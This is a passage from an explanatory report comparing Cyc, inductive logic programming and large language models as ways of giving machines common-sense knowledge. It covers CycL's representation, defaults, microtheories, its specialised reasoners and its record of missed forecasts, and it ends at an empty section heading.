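# Cyc, inductive logic programming and language models: three ways of giving machines common-sense knowledge

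## What problem were Cyc and inductive logic programming meant to solve?

An old question in artificial intelligence is how a machine can acquire the knowledge that people take for granted. This report compares three approaches to it. Cyc is a computer system whose makers have tried to write down common sense in formal logic, one statement at a time. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Inductive logic programming, which the British computer scientist Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, is a branch of machine learning in which programs work out logical rules from examples. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, came much later and picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing the rules.

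Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows, but seldom states, about everyday objects, people and events. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, that you can usually see their noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, distinguished the factual knowledge in encyclopedia articles from common sense, which is what the articles' writers assume the reader already has.

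Programs need common-sense knowledge as soon as they deal with ordinary language. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat described two encyclopedia sentences, one about Napoleon's death on St Helena and one about Wellington's sadness at the news. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though neither sentence mentions it, because readers know that people live for one unbroken stretch of time and must be alive to be saddened.

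### The logic behind both programmes

Cyc and inductive logic programming are both based on predicate logic. A predicate names a property or a relation. The formula `parent(ann, bob)` means that Ann is a parent of Bob, and `parent(bob, carl)` means that Bob is a parent of Carl. General statements use variables, written here as capital letters, with the phrases "for all" and "there exists" to show whether a claim applies to everything or to at least one thing. "For all X there exists a Y such that `parent(Y, X)`" means that everyone has a parent. If the order of the phrases is reversed, "there exists a Y such that for all X `parent(Y, X)`" means that one person is the parent of everyone.

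A clause is a rule of the form "head if body":

`grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)`

For all X and Z, X is a grandparent of Z if some Y is a child of X and a parent of Z. A logic program is a list of facts and clauses like this one.

The two facts about Ann, Bob and Carl, together with this clause, entail `grandparent(ann, carl)`. This means that `grandparent(ann, carl)` is true in every situation where the clause and both facts are true. A program can derive it mechanically by substituting Ann for X, Bob for Y and Carl for Z, checking that both conditions in the body match known facts, and adding the resulting head to those facts. Deduction is reasoning from statements to what must follow from them.

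Induction works in the opposite direction, from examples to rules. Suppose a program has the two parent facts and is told that Ann is Carl's grandparent, but has no rule about grandparents. It must propose a rule that would account for the example. The clause above would, but so would "everyone is a grandparent of Carl". A further example, that Bob is not Carl's grandparent, can rule that out, but other wrong rules will still fit. Muggleton (1991) points out in *Inductive Logic Programming* that there may be infinitely many. A deduced conclusion must be true if its premises are, but an induced rule is a guess that needs further justification, such as being simple or holding up on new cases.

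### Telling a machine what everyone knows

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed using logic to give machines common sense at a conference in England in December 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes the Advice Taker, a program that had not yet been written. Users would improve its behaviour by making statements to it, and would need to know little about how it worked. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it could deduce on its own a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it had been told and what it already knew.

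McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. The premises include `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)` and `at(car, home)`, and also that home and airport are both in the county, that one can walk around the home and that one can drive around the county. One rule makes `at` transitive, so if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Other rules set out when walking or driving is possible and where the traveller ends up afterwards. The program should deduce from these that it can walk from the desk to the car, that it can then drive to the airport, and that doing both in that order reaches the goal. The last deduction is an instruction to start walking. McCarthy expected every premise except the goal and the traveller's present position to be in the machine's memory already, because anyone able to find their way around would know them. He only sketched how the program would pick those few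 premises out of everything else in memory.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the transitivity rule. A person "at" a desk is near it, and nearness is not transitive. If it were, a chain of near neighbours would put everything near everything else. Anyone writing common sense down in logic will meet this problem repeatedly, because a word that people use without trouble can cover several relations, each of which obeys different rules.

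McCarthy also argued that a program should be able to take in a piece of knowledge as a statement before anyone expects it to learn that knowledge for itself. Programs could in principle learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, represented as networks of artificial nerve cells or as ordinary computer code. But McCarthy argued that useful behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and that a small change in behaviour at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart in either representation. This argument counts directly against the neural networks from which language models later grew, and in 1958 there was little evidence to contradict it.

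### Expert systems and where they broke

Expert systems, the programs that made knowledge commercially interesting, were much narrower than the Advice Taker. An expert system stores a specialist's know-how as if-then rules and uses an inference engine, a program that derives new statements from those rules. Dendral, an early expert system at Stanford, worked out the structure of chemical compounds. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Dendral's co-creator Edward Feigenbaum report that for one typical problem, geometry alone left nearly 43 million candidate structures, and rules taken from chemists cut that to one.

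These systems failed abruptly outside their own subject, and critics called them brittle. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, used the word to mean that such programs were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. In its intended use, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals or death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

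In the best-known illustration of brittleness, Lenat imagined showing a rusty old car to a program for diagnosing skin disease, which could diagnose measles from the reddish spots. No actual program is on record as having done this. The MYCIN case is better evidence because it involves a real system and a mistake that could matter.

Another example shows why adding more medical rules would not have solved the problem. Suppose a system has the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has some condition and the patient says yes, the patient has it. Lenat explained in the lecture that this rule eventually produces a wrong diagnosis because somebody has lied, perhaps about insanity in the family. The engineer adds an "unless" for things a patient might lie about, and then finds another exception. These exceptions have little to do with medicine and depend on what everyone knows about people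 and conversation. The specialist left them out because they were too obvious to mention.

### The bottleneck, and a conclusion from two stalled programs

Writing the rules was also slow. A specialist known as a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, wrote rules, ran them, showed the expert the mistakes and wrote more. Lenat put the number of competent knowledge engineers in the world at twenty or thirty, and compared their training to that of a medieval guild. He wanted to get past this knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and so did Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine intelligence at Edinburgh who taught Muggleton, but they took nearly opposite approaches.

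Lenat's approach grew out of two programs designed to make discoveries. One of them, AM (the Automated Mathematician), was his doctoral project at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about 110 simple concepts, mostly about sets and functions, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for guessing what is worth trying. One heuristic was to take a function, pick an extreme value among its results and find which inputs produce it. Applied to set intersection, whose extreme result is the empty set, this heuristic yields the concept of sets with no members in common. AM reached the concept of prime numbers through steps like this, and its heuristics marked it as interesting.

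AM eventually stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. A successor, Eurisko, was meant to discover heuristics as well. That proved far harder than Lenat had expected, although Eurisko had some successes, and Lenat applied it to subjects as far from mathematics as naval ship design. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

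By 1987, after Eurisko had run for several thousand hours in half a dozen subjects, Lenat had decided that it needed to start with a large part of ordinary human knowledge. Computing time and a lack of new ways to represent ideas were not what limited it. New things are learned by relating them to old ones, so a program that begins with little knowledge learns little. Lenat concluded that people would have to build the initial stock of knowledge by hand. Once the stock was big enough, he believed, the machine could add to it by reading and eventually by making its own discoveries. Cyc was to be that stock, and its makers planned to build it in about a decade.

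Lenat was more confident in this inference than the evidence justified. There is good evidence that AM and Eurisko stalled, but a lack of everyday knowledge is only one of several possible explanations. Lenat's own earlier paper with Brown had attributed much of the problem to the difficulty of finding a representation in which small changes to a heuristic produced useful new ones. Nor had anyone shown that a million everyday facts would help a program discover mathematics. Lenat acknowledged that this was an empirical question and proposed to answer it by building Cyc.

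### Learning the rules instead

Michie doubted that experts could supply the rules at all. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) reports that in tests at Edinburgh, experts could put less of a skill into words the more complex it was, and their explanations failed surprisingly early. Experts still manage to train apprentices, mostly with well-chosen examples, so Michie wanted machines to learn the same way.

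In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski and colleagues at the University of Illinois built two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 diseases of soybean plants. They drew up one set by interviewing a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen. A program induced the other from 307 diagnosed cases, each described by 35 features. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time and the induced rules more than 99%, with one plant misclassified. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then abandoned them and adopted the program's. As Michie noted, an expert still has to choose which features to record, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

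The learning programs of the time were also limited because they described each case by a fixed list of attributes, such as leaf colour or a patient's temperature. In the family example, no rule about each person's age, height and eye colour could define a grandparent, because being a grandparent is a relation between people. Muggleton listed this among the shortcomings of existing learners, which also could not use background knowledge (the facts and rules a system is given before it learns) or go beyond a vocabulary that somebody else had fixed. Inductive logic programming, the proposed remedy, would take in examples and background knowledge written as logic and produce clauses with variables.

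Muggleton asked where axioms come from if all reasoning starts from them, a question that also applies to Cyc. Lenat expected people to type them in, while Muggleton wanted machines to induce them from particular facts. Their views still overlapped, since Muggleton also thought that human learners draw on vast amounts of background knowledge and saw a program's inability to do so as a fault.

Inductive logic programming was a general method for learning relational rules, not a common-sense project. The early applications in Muggleton's paper concern water levels in a U-shaped tube, a satellite's power supply and protein folding. It belongs beside Cyc because it learns general rules with variables, the form of statement that Cyc's staff entered by hand. An example is "If a thing is inside a container and someone moves the container, the thing moves too." A method that could learn such rules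 from examples would, in principle, have made entering them by hand unnecessary.

### What a language model is

In 1987 Lenat mocked several hopes for an easy road to intelligence, including "If only our neural net were big enough." Language models are, roughly, the result of pursuing that hope. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

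Training starts with roughly random parameters. The network receives real text, such as "Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, so Ann is Carl's", and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then calculates the error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The error is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the input and runs again.

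Developers then train the model further, using examples of instructions with good responses, ratings of its answers by people or other models, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Nobody has to enter the clause that defines a grandparent at any stage. If the model reliably completes the sentence about Ann with "grandmother", whatever allows it to do so is somewhere in its parameters, and no programmer put it there as a statement that could be looked up.

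## How does Cyc represent common sense and reason with it?

Cyc stores every piece of knowledge as a statement, called an assertion, that a person can find, read and change. Assertions are written in a formal language, CycL, and together make up the knowledge base that Cyc's inference engine reasons from. Some are facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and others are general rules, such as that people love their children. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), an overview by Cycorp, the company that took over the project from MCC in 1995, puts the knowledge base at more than 25 million assertions about roughly 1.5 million concepts.

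### Concepts and predicates

CycL's basic vocabulary consists of constants, each of which names one concept. A constant can name an individual, such as `France`, or a collection, such as `Dog`, which contains all dogs. The predicate comes first inside the brackets, so `(capitalCity France Paris)` means that the capital of France is Paris. Two predicates do most of the work of organising the vocabulary. `isa` makes something a member of a collection, and `genls` makes every member of one collection a member of another:

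```
(isa Fido Dog)
(genls Dog Mammal)
(genls Mammal Animal)
```

If X is a member of A, and A `genls` B, then X is a member of B. Applying this rule twice shows that Fido is an animal. Chaining `isa` statements in the same way would lead to a false conclusion, because Fido is a dog and `Dog` is a species, but Fido is not a species.

The resulting catalogue of concepts is Cyc's ontology. A concept can have several parents, because a table may be wooden, black and flat at once. The wood matters if the question is about a fire, and the flatness if it is about where to put down a cup.

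CycL also records what kinds of thing each predicate can apply to. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, describes the predicate `biologicalMother`, which relates an animal to a female animal. Cyc can therefore reject the CycL version of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" without a rule about people and numbers. Another assertion puts `biologicalMother` in the collection of irreflexive predicates, which are relations that nothing can have to itself. One axiom covers the whole collection, so nobody has to state separately that no animal is its own mother.

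Functions build new concepts from existing ones. `(LiquidFn Nitrogen)` denotes liquid nitrogen, and `(BorderBetweenFn Sweden Norway)` denotes the border between the two countries. Without functions, someone would have to create a constant for every liquid and every border.

English words are a poor guide to which concepts Cyc needs, because one word can cover several relations. Bar-Hillel had objected that McCarthy's "at" did this, and Cyc's makers split such words into separate concepts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat counted about 75 kinds of "in", such as coffee in a cup, air in a room and a person in a jacket. Each kind has its own rules. If someone turns the cup upside down, the coffee falls out, but sugar dissolved in the coffee does not separate from it.

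This language is more elaborate than the one Lenat's team started with. In 1984 they used frames and slots, in which each concept has a list of attributes and values. Frames work for "Fred's wife is Wilma", which relates two things. Lenat and colleagues found them awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three, and for statements about what someone believes or wants. Frames are also awkward for statements about other statements, such as that an expert entered most of the meningitis rules in 1975.

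By the late 1980s the team had moved to predicate logic with extensions for all of these. CycL became a higher-order logic, whose variables can stand for predicates and whole statements as well as objects.

### Events as objects

The sentence "John gave Mary a book last August" could be written as a relation with three arguments, `gave(john, mary, book)`, but this omits the date. A fourth argument could hold the date, but other sentences may include a place or a reason, and each new detail would change the predicate and every rule that uses it.

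Cyc avoids this by giving the event a name of its own and attaching the details to it. In simplified notation:

```
(isa Giving1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving1 John)
(recipient Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
(dateOfEvent Giving1 (MonthFn August (YearFn 2026)))
```

Anyone who later learns where `Giving1` happened can add a line without changing the rest. General rules about giving, such as that the recipient has the object afterwards, apply to `Giving1` because it is a member of `GivingEvent`.

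Matuszek and colleagues use Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520 as an example. They represent the gathering as one event, attended by Luther and at least forty students, and the burning as a smaller event within it. They also had to specify that the fire destroyed a copy of the document. Otherwise Cyc could have concluded that the text itself no longer existed, as if burning one copy of *Moby Dick* destroyed the novel.

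### Saying things once

Cyc's staff find many of their assertions by reading ordinary text and asking what its writer took for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers know that "its head" means the horse's, and that "its roof" would mean the barn's. The assertions behind this are that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns do not have heads.

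Before entering an assertion, the writer tries to generalise it as far as possible. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". A software tool helps the writer move up the ontology from horse to physical object and from leg to physical part. Generalising further would be a mistake, because different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

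One general rule can replace millions of separate assertions in Cyc. Stating facts such as "no moose is a mouse" separately for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take about 50 million assertions. Cyc's staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, which is to assume that two kinds have no members in common unless a chain of links makes one a subkind of the other.

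To check whether a moose can be a mouse, Cyc looks for a chain of links from moose up to mouse, or from mouse up to moose. It finds neither, so it answers no. This rule relies on the classification being complete. If nobody had entered the link from poodle to dog, Cyc would conclude that no poodle is a dog.

The same method works for jobs. In 1995 Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One assertion that different professions rarely overlap, together with about a thousand links such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced another million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons". General rules also let Cyc answer questions that nobody anticipated. For example, Lenat and Marcus ask how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, and Cyc can answer from what it knows about people in general. Even so, Cyc needed tens of millions of assertions, most of them written by hand.

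### Defaults and exceptions

Nearly all of these rules have exceptions. Penguins, for example, are birds that do not fly. In classical logic, a single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, and a knowledge base that contains both this rule and the fact that a particular penguin is a flightless bird is inconsistent.

A contradiction is disastrous in classical logic because it entails every statement. Suppose the knowledge base entails both that Pip the penguin flies and that Pip does not fly. If Pip flies, then "Pip flies or Paris is in Peru" is true, since an "or" statement is true when at least one of its parts is. But Pip does not fly, so Paris must be in Peru.

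Cyc therefore treats most assertions as default-true, which means that they hold unless something more specific overrides them. A small number, such as the rules of arithmetic, hold without exception. "Dogs have four legs" is default-true:

`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

An exception can cover a whole kind, such as penguins, which are birds that can't fly, or one individual, such as a dog that has lost a leg. Exceptions can also have exceptions. For example, teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers mostly do not, although a gym teacher recovering from an injury may have to.

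When defaults conflict, the inference engine collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to decide which to prefer. Lenat and Marcus give the case of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. In the example, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque at home, which is an argument that he speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the second argument because it is about a more specific group. If Cyc cannot rank strong arguments on both sides, it accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

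Cyc's preferences between defaults are stored as assertions in the knowledge base. Guha (1990), in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, explains that the best way of choosing between defaults was likely to change from time to time. Storing the preferences this way let the team revise them without rebuilding the underlying logic.

Each assertion in Cyc originally carried a number for how certain it was. This failed because the staff had to invent the numbers. For example, nobody knows whether the chance of seeing someone's nose but not their heart is 0.99982. Builders of expert systems had ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would take priority over another. Each new number also ranked its assertion against hundreds of thousands of others that its author had never considered. Cyc's developers replaced most of the numbers with explicit comparisons such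 as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B". These were easier to manage, but they left Cyc without a general way to calculate how doubt builds up over a long argument.

### Microtheories

Some apparent contradictions come from a change of circumstances. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but they can't see anything in total darkness. Cyc handles this with named contexts called microtheories. Each assertion belongs to at least one microtheory. The assertions within a microtheory must be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. For instance, Cyc can name several Jedi when using a *Star Wars* microtheory, even though it can answer that there are none when using the real-world one.

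The team took about five years to accept that the whole knowledge base could not be consistent. Lenat compared it to the Earth's surface, which is round although people can treat their own neighbourhood as flat. Neighbouring contexts mostly agree, and contexts further apart disagree more.

A microtheory also contains its shared assumptions in one place. "Fluorine is a gas" belongs to a microtheory about normal physical conditions, so the assertion does not have to mention temperature or pressure. If the program uses an assertion in another context, it must also carry over any assumptions that the two contexts do not share. The assertion about noses depends on the assumption that there is enough light, which is false in the dark room, so there is no real contradiction.

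Microtheories can inherit from more general ones. What is true throughout Texas normally holds in Austin, so nobody has to enter it again for Austin. Because microtheories are also objects in the ontology, Cyc can have rules about them. An important use of such rules is to determine where a conclusion holds when its premises come from different contexts. By 2023 about 10,000 contexts had names, and functions could combine these into others. Dividing knowledge into microtheories also saves time, since the inference engine can ignore those irrelevant to a question.

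Cyc's developers also used small theories to handle old philosophical problems such as time, cause and substance. For each, they wrote several accounts that together covered the common cases, rather than looking for a single correct one. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1997) reviewed how Cyc handled substance, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the problem of working out what stays the same when something changes. He called the solutions "disappointingly weak". The team could reply that a program needs to know that half a lump of peanut butter is peanut butter, but doesn't need a theory of substance. That is reasonable for the common cases, but it doesn't address the uncommon ones, where brittle programs fail.

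### Is the parent smiling?

To illustrate how Cyc's assertions combine, Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

In logic, the situation becomes one long statement, A0. It has three variables: p is the person, d is the daughter and e is the event. A0 states that d is p's daughter, that p sees e, that e is an event of walking and that d performs it. It adds that d did not perform any earlier event of walking, which is how it expresses "first". Six common-sense axioms connect the situation to the question:

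- A1: People love their children.
- A2: Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- A3: People smile when something makes them happy.
- A4: Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment for a person.
- A5: Someone who sees an event knows who is doing it and what they are doing.
- A6: A person's daughter is one of their children.

A1, for example, is short for "for all x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y".

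The question is whether `expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling)` is true. The program begins by assuming that it is false, a statement that Lenat and Marcus call NQ, for "negated question". It then combines the available statements, looking for a contradiction. To combine two statements it has to unify them, which means finding values for their variables that make parts of them match. Each new conclusion, or lemma, becomes available for later steps. Lenat and Marcus give the first two lemmas and estimate that about half a dozen more steps follow. In outline, the argument can go like this:

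1. From A6 and A1: people love their daughters.
2. From lemma 1 and A0: p loves d.
3. From A5 and A0: p knows that d is walking.
4. From A4 and A0: d's walking is a significant accomplishment.
5. From A2 and lemmas 2, 3 and 4: the event makes p happy.
6. From A3 and lemma 5: p is smiling during the event.

Lemma 6 contradicts NQ, so if A0 to A6 are all true, NQ must be false and p is smiling. The list of steps also explains why this conclusion follows.

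Lemma 5 does not follow from the six axioms alone. A5 implies that the parent knows the child is walking, but A2 requires the parent to know that this is an accomplishment, and it is one only because the child has never walked before. A parent who wrongly believed that the child had walked yesterday might not react in the same way. Cyc would need another assertion, perhaps that parents usually know whether their child can walk. Human readers assume this without noticing, which is a large part of why writing down common sense takes so long.

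Each step is logically valid, but the conclusion is not certain because the axioms are only true by default. Some parents do not love their children, and a happy person may be too surprised to smile. If six such defaults each held independently in 95% of cases, all six would hold in only about 74%. With a hundred independent defaults that each held in 99% of cases, all would hold in about 37%. The conclusion could also be true for other reasons, so its probability may be higher, but these figures show how support can weaken over a long chain.

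Cycorp reports that its applications typically produce chains of hundreds or even thousands of reasoning steps. Such chains can be reliable only if most of the steps have almost no exceptions, like the step from dog to mammal. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the risk of error and call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc would also look for counterarguments, for instance that the child is walking towards a staircase and the parent is alarmed.

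### Expressive, fast or complete

The example needed only a few axioms, and Lenat and Marcus had already picked them out. An inference engine has to find the relevant axioms among millions. One common method is to work backwards from the question. Given a rule "P(x) implies Q(x)", the program can try to show that Q holds for an object by showing that P does. Usually several rules could apply to each question, and each rule produces a new question. With ten choices at each point, a search six steps deep has a million paths.

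Cyc's makers wanted a language that could express anything people say, and they wanted answers in seconds. Ideally, they also wanted complete inference, meaning that the program would eventually find everything that follows from its knowledge. Mathematical results limit how far these aims can be combined. First-order logic, in which variables stand only for objects, has complete proof methods, but they may run forever when the statement being tested does not follow from what the program knows. Higher-order logic, on its standard interpretation, has no complete proof method.

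Most builders of symbolic systems have kept their programs fast by limiting what can be said in the language that the programs reason with. Many companies, for example, store facts in knowledge graphs, which link pairs of things, such as a building and its height. A program can search these graphs quickly, but they cannot easily express what Juliet thought Romeo would think when he heard that she was dead. Lenat's team kept a language that could express such thoughts, and accepted that Cyc would sometimes miss conclusions that follow from its facts.

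### Two levels and a thousand reasoners

Cyc's makers stored knowledge at two levels for speed. People write assertions in CycL at what the makers call the epistemological level, which is meant to express knowledge clearly. The heuristic level deliberately duplicates that knowledge in other forms designed for fast computation. An assertion may have several of these extra representations, each with its own data structure and algorithm.

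Transitive relations are the simplest case. Cyc should know that dogs are at least partly tangible, but about a dozen `genls` links lie between `Dog` and `PartiallyTangible`. A general theorem prover would have to search for this chain each time. A specialised reasoner works out all the indirect links in advance and stores them, so the program can look up the answer in one step. This saves time but uses more memory, since a chain of 12 links yields 78 stored pairs. It also makes negative answers quick, as the rule about moose and mice requires, because if a pair is not in the store, no chain of links exists.

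Other reasoners have much narrower uses. One solves sets of linear equations, another applies the quadratic formula and a third balances chemical equations. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

The reasoners work on the same problem and share their results. When a question comes in, the system checks which reasoners could make progress and runs the most efficient one. That reasoner may solve part of the problem and leave smaller questions, which go back to the whole group. This continues until the system has an answer or runs out of time. Each reasoner also has its own time limit, and the system interrupts any that exceed it.

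Cyc also has rules that guide the search, such as trying to disprove a statement after attempts to prove it have failed. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 90% of its time running reasoners on the problem, 9% deciding whether to change tactics and 1% considering a different overall strategy.

Cyc's staff often add new reasoners because an application is too slow. When Cyc gets the right answer but takes too long, they show its steps to experts at the task and ask how the experts avoid such laborious reasoning. The chemical reasoner began this way, after experts showed the team a special notation that made balancing equations easy.

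### Switching off the general prover

Cyc also had a general theorem prover to back up all its specialised reasoners. It worked directly on CycL and could in principle attempt any problem, but it was so slow that Cyc used it only as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that it had timed out on more than a million successive queries. The team looked further back and found that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the paper, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

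These queries reached the prover only after everything else had failed, so they were unusually hard, and the result does not show that general theorem provers are useless. The team removed the fallback that could, in principle, have used any assertion in the knowledge base in any combination, but Cyc kept deducing things from rules. *Controlling Search in Very large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016) describes it still working backwards through them, with heuristics to choose which path to follow next.

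Cyc's practical reasoning power therefore came from its specialised algorithms, its rules for guiding search and the simple structure of much of its knowledge. According to the 2016 paper, the inference engine in its default mode used 986,965 `genls` facts, which state only that one collection falls under another, and 99,238 rules of the form "if P(x, y) and Q(y, z), then R(x, z)", the same form as the grandparent clause. The first-step example is misleading because it uses proof by contradiction, the method of the general prover, which by 2023 had been off for about a decade.

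The disclosure also weakens one of Cycorp's claims. Its 2021 overview states that if a person would infer something from a set of English sentences, Cyc will infer the CycL equivalent from their CycL versions. But even if a statement can be expressed in CycL, none of the reasoners may be able to use it within the time allowed. Cyc may then be unable to tell whether the conclusion does not follow or whether it did not find the argument.

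Cyc's users could add knowledge by stating it, as McCarthy had hoped for the Advice Taker. But a programmer sometimes had to write a new algorithm before Cyc could use the new assertions fast enough, so the team was writing both knowledge and methods of reasoning by hand.

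## Did Cyc do what its makers said it would?

Cyc's makers planned to enter knowledge by hand only at first. They expected that once the knowledge base was large enough, the program would learn the rest mostly by reading. Lenat compared the initial hand entry to priming a pump. Cyc has never reached the stage of learning mostly by reading, although its knowledge base grew past several of the sizes at which Lenat had expected it to.

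### The plan of 1985

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues proposed to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, which they sorted into roughly 400 types. Two articles belonged to the same type if someone could encode the second by copying and editing the encoding of the first, as with lions and tigers. The articles on cheese and cheesemaking needed separate types.

A small group of researchers would first encode one article of each type, along with the common sense needed to understand it. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would encode the other 99% of the articles by copying and editing existing entries. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team allowed a day's work per paragraph, so it estimated that the job would take about 150 person-years. Products would follow in the mid to late 1990s.

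The first article the Cyc team tried to encode was three sentences about coke, the fuel that remains after coal is heated without air. Even the word "hard" caused trouble, because coke is hard for a fuel but not compared with diamond, so the team had to invent an attribute that compares a thing with others of its kind. Then they wrote down what the article left out. For example, half a piece of coke is still coke, and nobody would make coke from coal unless the coke was worth more. The team was surprised by how much of this unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

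In autumn 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team expected this to fall to about one new concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand, because later articles would reuse concepts added for earlier ones. Without that fall, the second phase would take a lot of work.

The 1985 paper was unusually explicit about what would count as failure. If the number of new concepts per article did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and the team would need new tools. If they could not encode one article of each type within a few years, they would have to rethink the whole project. They also planned to connect Cyc to other AI programs and measure whether those programs improved. But they allowed that a lack of improvement might only mean that Cyc was still too small, an excuse that would remain available for as long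 as the knowledge base was growing.

Outsiders never saw the results of most of these tests. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

The plan changed within a few years. Lenat's team switched from encoding what the encyclopedia articles said to encoding what readers already had to know to understand them, and around 1990 they rewrote the knowledge base in a more expressive logic. The 1985 paper had assumed that AI researchers already understood representation and inference well enough, and that somebody only had to do the work. Lenat later counted about 150 technical obstacles that the team had to overcome by 1990.

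### Later forecasts

Lenat and his colleagues made new forecasts as the old dates approached. Lenat and Guha wrote in their 1990 midterm report that the project might conclude in another five years, and Lenat gave a new timetable in 1995. Clive Thompson, in *The Know-It-All Machine* (2001), and Gary Anthes, in *Computerizing Common Sense* (2002), reported what Lenat expected from opening Cyc to the public. Will Knight's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports Lenat's statement that Cyc was more or less done.

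| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993, for about 150 person-years of work | By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and had a million assertions, mostly about what articles leave unsaid |
| 1990 | Project possibly complete in five years, with Cyc learning mainly by reading from about 1995 | In 1995 Cyc still depended on knowledge entered by hand |
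| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In a 2006 trial, about half of the CycL sentences produced from English were correct |
| 2001–2002 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help, and all that humanity knows by about 2011 | About 15 million assertions in 2017 and 30 million in 2022 |
| 2016 | General knowledge essentially done, with mostly specialist knowledge left to add | Cycorp sold Cyc to companies, but in 2023 people still checked every new axiom |

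Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. According to his 1995 article, the original idea was that a million hand-written axioms would be enough for the program to start collecting knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. Cyc had a million axioms by then. But in 1991 Lenat had told *Scientific American* that the break-even point was about ten million facts, and ten years later he was aiming for 100 million, his estimate of what a typical person knows. In 2015, with about 15 million assertions in the knowledge base, he said the pump was 95% primed.

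Another target was a million concepts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had collected several rough estimates, all close to that number. The computer scientist Alan Kay, for instance, multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Cyc had about 1.5 million concepts by 2021.

Lenat reasonably called the exact number of assertions a red herring, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones, so a knowledge base could become more capable while getting smaller. But if the count is a poor measure of what a program knows, it also can't show that the program is 95% of the way to learning by itself. A better measure would have been how much correct knowledge Cyc could add per hour of human help, tracked from year to year, but Cycorp has not published those figures.

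### Size and cost

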